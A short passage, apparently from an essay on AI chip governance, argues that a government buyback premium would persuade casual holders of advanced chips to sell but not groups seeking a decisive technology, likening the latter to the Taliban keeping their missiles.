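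A premium would still not persuade every holder to sell. Someone who kept a few dozen chips out of inertia or fear of prosecution might gladly accept it. A group that believed its chips could produce a decisive technology would probably refuse any price a government could justify to taxpayers, as the Taliban did with their missiles. It would give up the chips only if they were discovered.
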